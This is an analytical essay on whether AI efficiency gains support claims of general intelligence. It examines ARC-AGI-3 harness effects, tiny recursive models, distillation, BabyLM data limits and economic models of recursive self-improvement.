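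The number of actions depends on both how quickly a player learns the rules and how well it plans. Suppose a model needs 20 moves to discover the rules and then takes the shortest route, which is 30 moves. A person discovers the rules in 10 moves but then takes an indirect route of 50. The model scores better, with a total of 50 moves to the person's 60. ARC Prize describes action efficiency as a measure of how much experience a system required, but in this example the model gets the better score despite needing twice as much experience to learn the game.

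People also had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 per completed game and had 90 minutes, so they could earn more by playing quickly. Pressing a key to see what it does takes a second, whereas thinking it through might take a minute. Some testers did restart a level to finish it in fewer moves, but a group paid to use as few as possible would probably have set a harder baseline. Astra leads under the benchmark's rules, but that doesn't establish that people couldn't have finished in as few moves.

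### What the harness changed

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

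The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. Games can run much longer. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the main point. In the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. These figures compare matched results, so they are better evidence of a saving than the total costs.

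Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). With reasoning turned off, the harness should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from how it stored and summarised the history.

The title of Constantin's article exaggerates, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. Better memory let Astra use an ability that the older model had much less of. Constantin is right that people should not compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many did, because the lower score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

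Whether to allow such features depends on what they contain. ARC Prize at first excluded all harnesses from official scores, so that a score would not reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on other public games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The evidence is more mixed, because the researchers had not worked with either game and the harness still helped greatly on one of them.

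Chollet took a different position in July. In comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses. The Standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get.

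### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra met the benchmark's target of human-level action efficiency on the semi-private games. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. It had warned at launch that a full score would not prove general intelligence.

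ARC Prize's main reason is that the games are narrow. They all use the same kind of grid and a handful of controls. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal, unlike much of what people have to learn. ARC Prize also believes that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra still scores well below 100%. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

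Another difficulty is that the action count leaves out any training on similar games before the test. ARC Prize suspects that models had such training for its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning about an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

Claude Opus 5 shows some signs of specialised training, though no comparable evidence has come out about Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules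 in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't establish what Anthropic trained the model on.

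## When does an efficiency gain support a claim of general intelligence?

A model may need few moves to solve a new game because it learns quickly, or because its developer trained it on similar games before the test. Savings in money and energy can have the same two explanations. To treat a saving as evidence of general intelligence, a tester therefore needs to know how the developer prepared the model before the test, and whether it is also efficient on tasks outside the test.

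### Paying in advance for a low running cost

Suppose a general AI system checks insurance claims for $2.00 each. An insurer spends $1 million preparing a specialised system by collecting old claims, training a smaller model on them and checking its decisions. The specialised system costs $0.10 per claim, which saves $1.90 each time. The insurer therefore recovers the $1 million after 1,000,000 ÷ 1.90, or about 526,000 claims.

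The full cost of a task is

cost per task = running cost + preparation cost ÷ number of tasks

With 10,000 claims, the specialised system costs $100.10 per claim. With 10 million, it costs $0.20, a tenth of what the general system costs.

This saving is poor evidence about other kinds of work. If the insurer had ten kinds of document to check, with 50,000 of each, the general system would process all of them for $1 million. The specialised systems would cost $10.05 million if each kind needed its own $1 million of preparation.

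Some of the preparation for one task may carry over to the next. If a second kind of document needs only $100,000 of preparation, instead of $1 million, because the model has already learned to read forms, the earlier preparation has saved $900,000. A preparation cost that keeps falling with each new kind of task is better evidence of generality than a low running cost.

Training the general system probably cost far more than $1 million, but its developer can spread that cost over everything the system does.

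### A tiny network that solves hard puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) shows how efficient a narrow system can be. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) builds it from a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. The network uses the puzzle, its current answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to update the answer. It runs this cycle three times per round for up to 16 rounds. This lets a very small network do a lot of computation, with up to 336 passes through the same two layers.

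On the ARC-AGI puzzles, it beat several much larger language models of the time.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | not public | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM also learned from little data. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, shuffling each in 1,000 ways that kept it valid, and TRM solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. It reached 85.3% on large mazes, also after 1,000 training examples. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

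But these scores come from separately trained networks. The Sudoku network cannot solve a maze. The design that was best at Sudoku scored 0% on mazes even after training on them, while the design that scored 85.3% on mazes scored only 74.7% on Sudoku. The language models could attempt all of these puzzles, and could also translate a letter or fix a program. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that different problems may need different designs, and that TRM can give only one answer to each question.

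TRM's low running cost also depends on training that costs about 80 times as much per puzzle. Training for the ARC-AGI puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is $720, or $1.80 for each of the 400 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a running time of 32 milliseconds per attempt on an H100. TRM makes 1,000 attempts per puzzle, on rotated, recoloured or shifted versions, and takes the most common answer, which requires about 32 seconds of chip time, or 2 cents.

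### Why the tiny network works

The resources used to train TRM matter because it has to train on a puzzle before it can solve it. A person works out an ARC-AGI puzzle's rule from its examples and applies that rule to a test grid. TRM instead receives only the test grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, and it learns what each label means by training on that puzzle's examples.

TRM inherited this method from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter system from the company Sapient. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM works only on puzzles whose labels it saw in training. Roye-Azar and colleagues found the same dependence in a published version of TRM, whose score fell from 40% to zero when they replaced the correct labels with blank or random ones.

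The labels also add to the model's size. Every altered version of a puzzle gets a separate label, and each label has its own list of 512 adjustable numbers. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 versions of each, the lists could contain up to 490 million numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself. The figure of 7 million parameters counts only the network.

To find out how much HRM learned from other puzzles, ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 puzzles in the test. It scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on 560 others. Most of its ability therefore came from practice on examples from the puzzles it had to solve. HRM never saw the test answers, so this was not cheating. But it learned during what looks like preparation, so the cost per puzzle should include that training. When ARC Prize ran training and testing together on 100 hidden puzzles, HRM scored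 32% at $1.48 per puzzle.

HRM's design mattered less than its inventors had suggested, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of it. Repeatedly refining the answer helped much more, mainly during training. Roye-Azar and colleagues likewise found that TRM scored 38.25% after its first cycle and 40.5% at the end. Taking the most common of 1,000 answers added 10.75 points to the score from a single attempt. They tested only one version of TRM, so other versions may improve more in later cycles.

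Some evidence suggests that preparation carries over to new puzzles of the same kind. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) trained a tiny recursive model on 1,280 public puzzles for over 700,000 steps, which took 48 hours on four H100s. Adapting the model to unseen competition puzzles took 12,500 more steps, less than 2% as many. It then solved only 6.67% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

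Later versions have mostly improved on the same types of puzzle. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the notes and the answer into one store and raised the published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. They cite another successor that solves 99.9% of the hard Sudokus.

CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is arguably better evidence of efficient learning than TRM, although its score is lower. ARC Prize (2025) describes it as a 76,000-parameter network that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card. Because it has no earlier training, those 20 minutes include all of its learning, but not the work of the people who designed it.

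### What a small model loses when it copies a large one

Distillation is another way to reduce the compute needed to run a model. It trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The student can copy both the teacher's answers and the probabilities the teacher assigns to the alternatives. If the teacher gives a handwritten 8 a small chance of being a 3, the student learns something about the shape of a 3.

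A student model can learn more than its training examples show directly. In a 2015 experiment, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Recognising digits is a narrow task, however, and the teacher's outputs covered nearly all of it. Distilling a general language model is harder. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. These students learned ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, the students closed little or none of the gap unless their training examples covered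 that kind of task well.

A benchmark can hide this loss. Suppose a student model costs a twentieth as much to run as its teacher. Both score 90% on the tasks the developer used to train the student to copy the teacher, but on other tasks the teacher scores 90% and the student 30%. A benchmark that includes only the first kind of task shows the same result at a twentieth of the cost. On a benchmark split equally between the two kinds, the teacher scores 90% and the student 60%, so the comparison no longer shows a twentyfold saving for the same result.

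The student model may still be the right choice for someone who needs only the tasks it learned by copying the teacher. But its low cost is not a sign of more general intelligence, and its reported training cost usually excludes what the developer spent on the teacher.

### Learning over a lifetime and learning a new task

Measured learning efficiency also depends on when the measurement starts. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to solve new games, but a count of actions leaves out everything it learned before the first move. Language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, so even one trillion words is about 10,000 times as many.

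BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child encounters. Its 2026 rules, as described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), limit both the size of the text collection and the total number of words the model is trained on, including repeats. Training on a thousand-word article ten times counts as 1,000 words toward the first limit and 10,000 toward the second. In the smaller English category, the limits are 10 million and 100 million words; in the larger category, they are 100 million and 1 billion.

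One of the contest's tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the intended answers about 89% of the time. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best leaderboard scores in the 2026 multilingual category as of 6 May. A model trained on about 100 million words scored 80.75% in English, and models trained on 50 million scored 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. Each language has its own test, so these figures don't show which language is easier to learn. Later entries may have scored higher.

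The results suggest that a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar these tests cover. They don't show that it learns as efficiently as a child, because grammar is only part of what a child learns. A child also sees, touches and gets replies, which a word count doesn't measure. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the contest's official tests also cover knowledge of the world and compare the order in which models and children learn words.

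Saving data may also require more computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that BabyLM limits the number of words and the number of passes through them, but not FLOP. A contestant who trains a network ten times as large on the same text uses about ten times as much computation but the same amount of data.

Training a model on more data beforehand can reduce the number of examples it needs to learn a new task. Suppose model A has read 10 trillion words and needs five examples to learn a new task, while model B has read 100 million words and needs 50 examples. If each example is 100 words long, A reads 4,500 fewer words per task. A would have to learn about 2.2 billion tasks before its total reading fell below B's. No person will ever learn that many tasks, but the copies of a widely used model might collectively.

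Whether to count a model's earlier training depends on the claim. A company that wants a model to learn its procedures from a short manual cares only about how many new examples the model needs. Someone who claims that the model learns better than a person should also count the earlier training. This difference matters most in fields with few written records, where no developer can supply trillions of relevant words beforehand.

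### Would cheaper AI make itself more capable?

A narrow saving could still matter if it started a chain of further improvements. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train models with half the computation. Its developer can use the saving to train a more capable model, which may find further savings more easily. Some researchers expect this loop to produce far more capable AI.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates this possibility from ordinary cost-cutting with the idea of recursive gain. A system achieves recursive gain if it helps build a successor that finds the next improvement of similar size with less work, or finds a bigger one with the same resources. If one model finds a 10% saving for $10,000 and its successor finds another 10% for $8,000, that is a recursive gain. If the successor needs $15,000, AI has become cheaper, but finding the next improvement has become harder.

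In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists work out when the loop would sustain itself. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed for a given capability halves. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, suppose that A improves at the rate

dA/dt = kA^ε

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, kA^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29%, so progress slows. If ε is 1, the growth rate is constant. If ε is 1.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41%, so each improvement speeds up the next. The economists call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires ε above 1.

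ε is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because good ideas become harder to find. The second is the effect past discoveries have by making AI more capable, which then helps produce new ones. If the direct effect is 0.4, the AI effect has to exceed 0.6 for ε to exceed 1.

To apply this to real data, the economists rewrite the condition as a product of three quantities that must exceed 1.

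| Quantity | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to growth of research effort | 1, since both roughly triple each year |
| Proportional rise in research effort for each point of AI capability | Unknown |
| Points of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold | 6.5 |

Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It is unknown how much each additional point raises the productivity of AI research, but the increase would have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

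Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives an estimate of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

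The economists think the staff's figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect that the most recent points added more than the early ones. A different choice for a single assumption can also change the result a lot.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
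| The economists' own figures | 15% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Human work makes up only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The last row uses Anson Ho's recent guess, which includes better data and post-training, and it reverses the conclusion. The calculation is therefore too fragile to show whether the loop is sustaining itself. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call it very loose and a first draft.

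### Does the loop run out of chips?

The main objection to the loop is that researchers need computation to test their ideas. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 promising ideas a week and enough chips to test them all. An AI system that raises the number of ideas to 1,000 adds little unless it can also predict which ones are worth testing. A shortage of chips would also limit gains in training, because some algorithms save more at large scale, and a laboratory that stops adding chips would miss part of that benefit.

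One reply is that efficiency gains free up chips. If a better method halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This helps less when an idea has to be tested at the size of the newest models, because that size keeps growing. Another reply is that more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still finance much of their spending. If the feedback from revenue to chips to more capable AI were strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone couldn't sustain it. That would support the prediction of much more capable AI, but not the claim that efficiency gains are enough to produce it.

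Neither side has strong evidence. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research work can replace experimental computation, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and Whitfill write in their note for METR that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to general intelligence, because it requires AI systems to become better at improving algorithms, but not at medicine, law or running a school. The economists therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a company's strategy is wise. A narrow system might still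 discover something that widens its abilities, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

The loop could also produce only a short period of progress, because some savings, such as those from using more of a chip's capacity, have a fixed limit. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to run out of easy improvements. In METR's speedrun test, the best agent made a well-optimised program only about 1.5% faster.

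Current results are closer to a test of whether new models have improved at finding savings than of whether savings create better models. The speedup that Anthropic's models achieved on the same starting program rose from 3-fold to 52-fold, but much of the models' improvement could have come from more computation and data. To test recursive gain directly, researchers would train two otherwise identical models on the same budget, using savings found by an earlier AI system for only one of them. They would then give both models the same new research problems and compare the resources their solutions required.

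### What better evidence would look like

To support a claim of general intelligence, an efficiency gain should appear on unfamiliar tasks in several fields. The measurement should include the resources used for preparation and search, and someone other than the developer should check the quality of the results.

Testers could first freeze the system so that its developer can't change it. Specialists in fields such as chemistry, accounting and repair work would then write new kinds of task and set the quality each solution must reach. Judges who don't know which system or person produced a solution would decide whether it passes. The testers would record all resources used after the freeze, including those used in failed attempts and any time people spent adapting the harness. A more general system should use few resources in most of the fields from the first few tasks, whereas a system prepared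 for a few fields should do so only in those.

Freezing the system prevents developers from preparing it for the exact tasks, but it leaves out the resources used in earlier training. Testers could report resource use with and without a share of that training, if developers disclosed how much it required. They should also report tasks that no earlier system could solve, since recent models have improved more by solving new tasks than by using fewer tokens.

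Existing studies meet different parts of this standard.

| Study | Unfamiliar tasks? | Several fields? | Preparation and search counted? | Quality checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Mostly: private games in a public format | No, only grid games | No | Yes, by ARC Prize |
| TRM | Only after training on each puzzle's examples | No, only puzzles, with a separate network for each type | Training time published, but not the search for the design | Yes, outsiders tested it on ARC-AGI-1 |
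| BabyLM | No, ordinary language | No | Words counted, but not computation | Yes, with shared tests |
| METR's speedrun test | No, a well-known program | No | Search counted, but not the agents' own training | Yes, with repeated runs and an expert review |
| AlphaEvolve | Partly: some unsolved problems | Partly: mathematics, software and chip design | No | Yes for the matrix method, no for savings inside Google |

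Independent checks are the most common strength of the five studies. AlphaEvolve covers the widest range, but a person has to supply a program that scores the answers, which rules out work whose quality a computer can't measure. METR counted the resources spent on search most carefully, but only for a single program that people had already optimised for nearly two years. None of the five combines unfamiliar tasks from several fields with a full account of the resources used.
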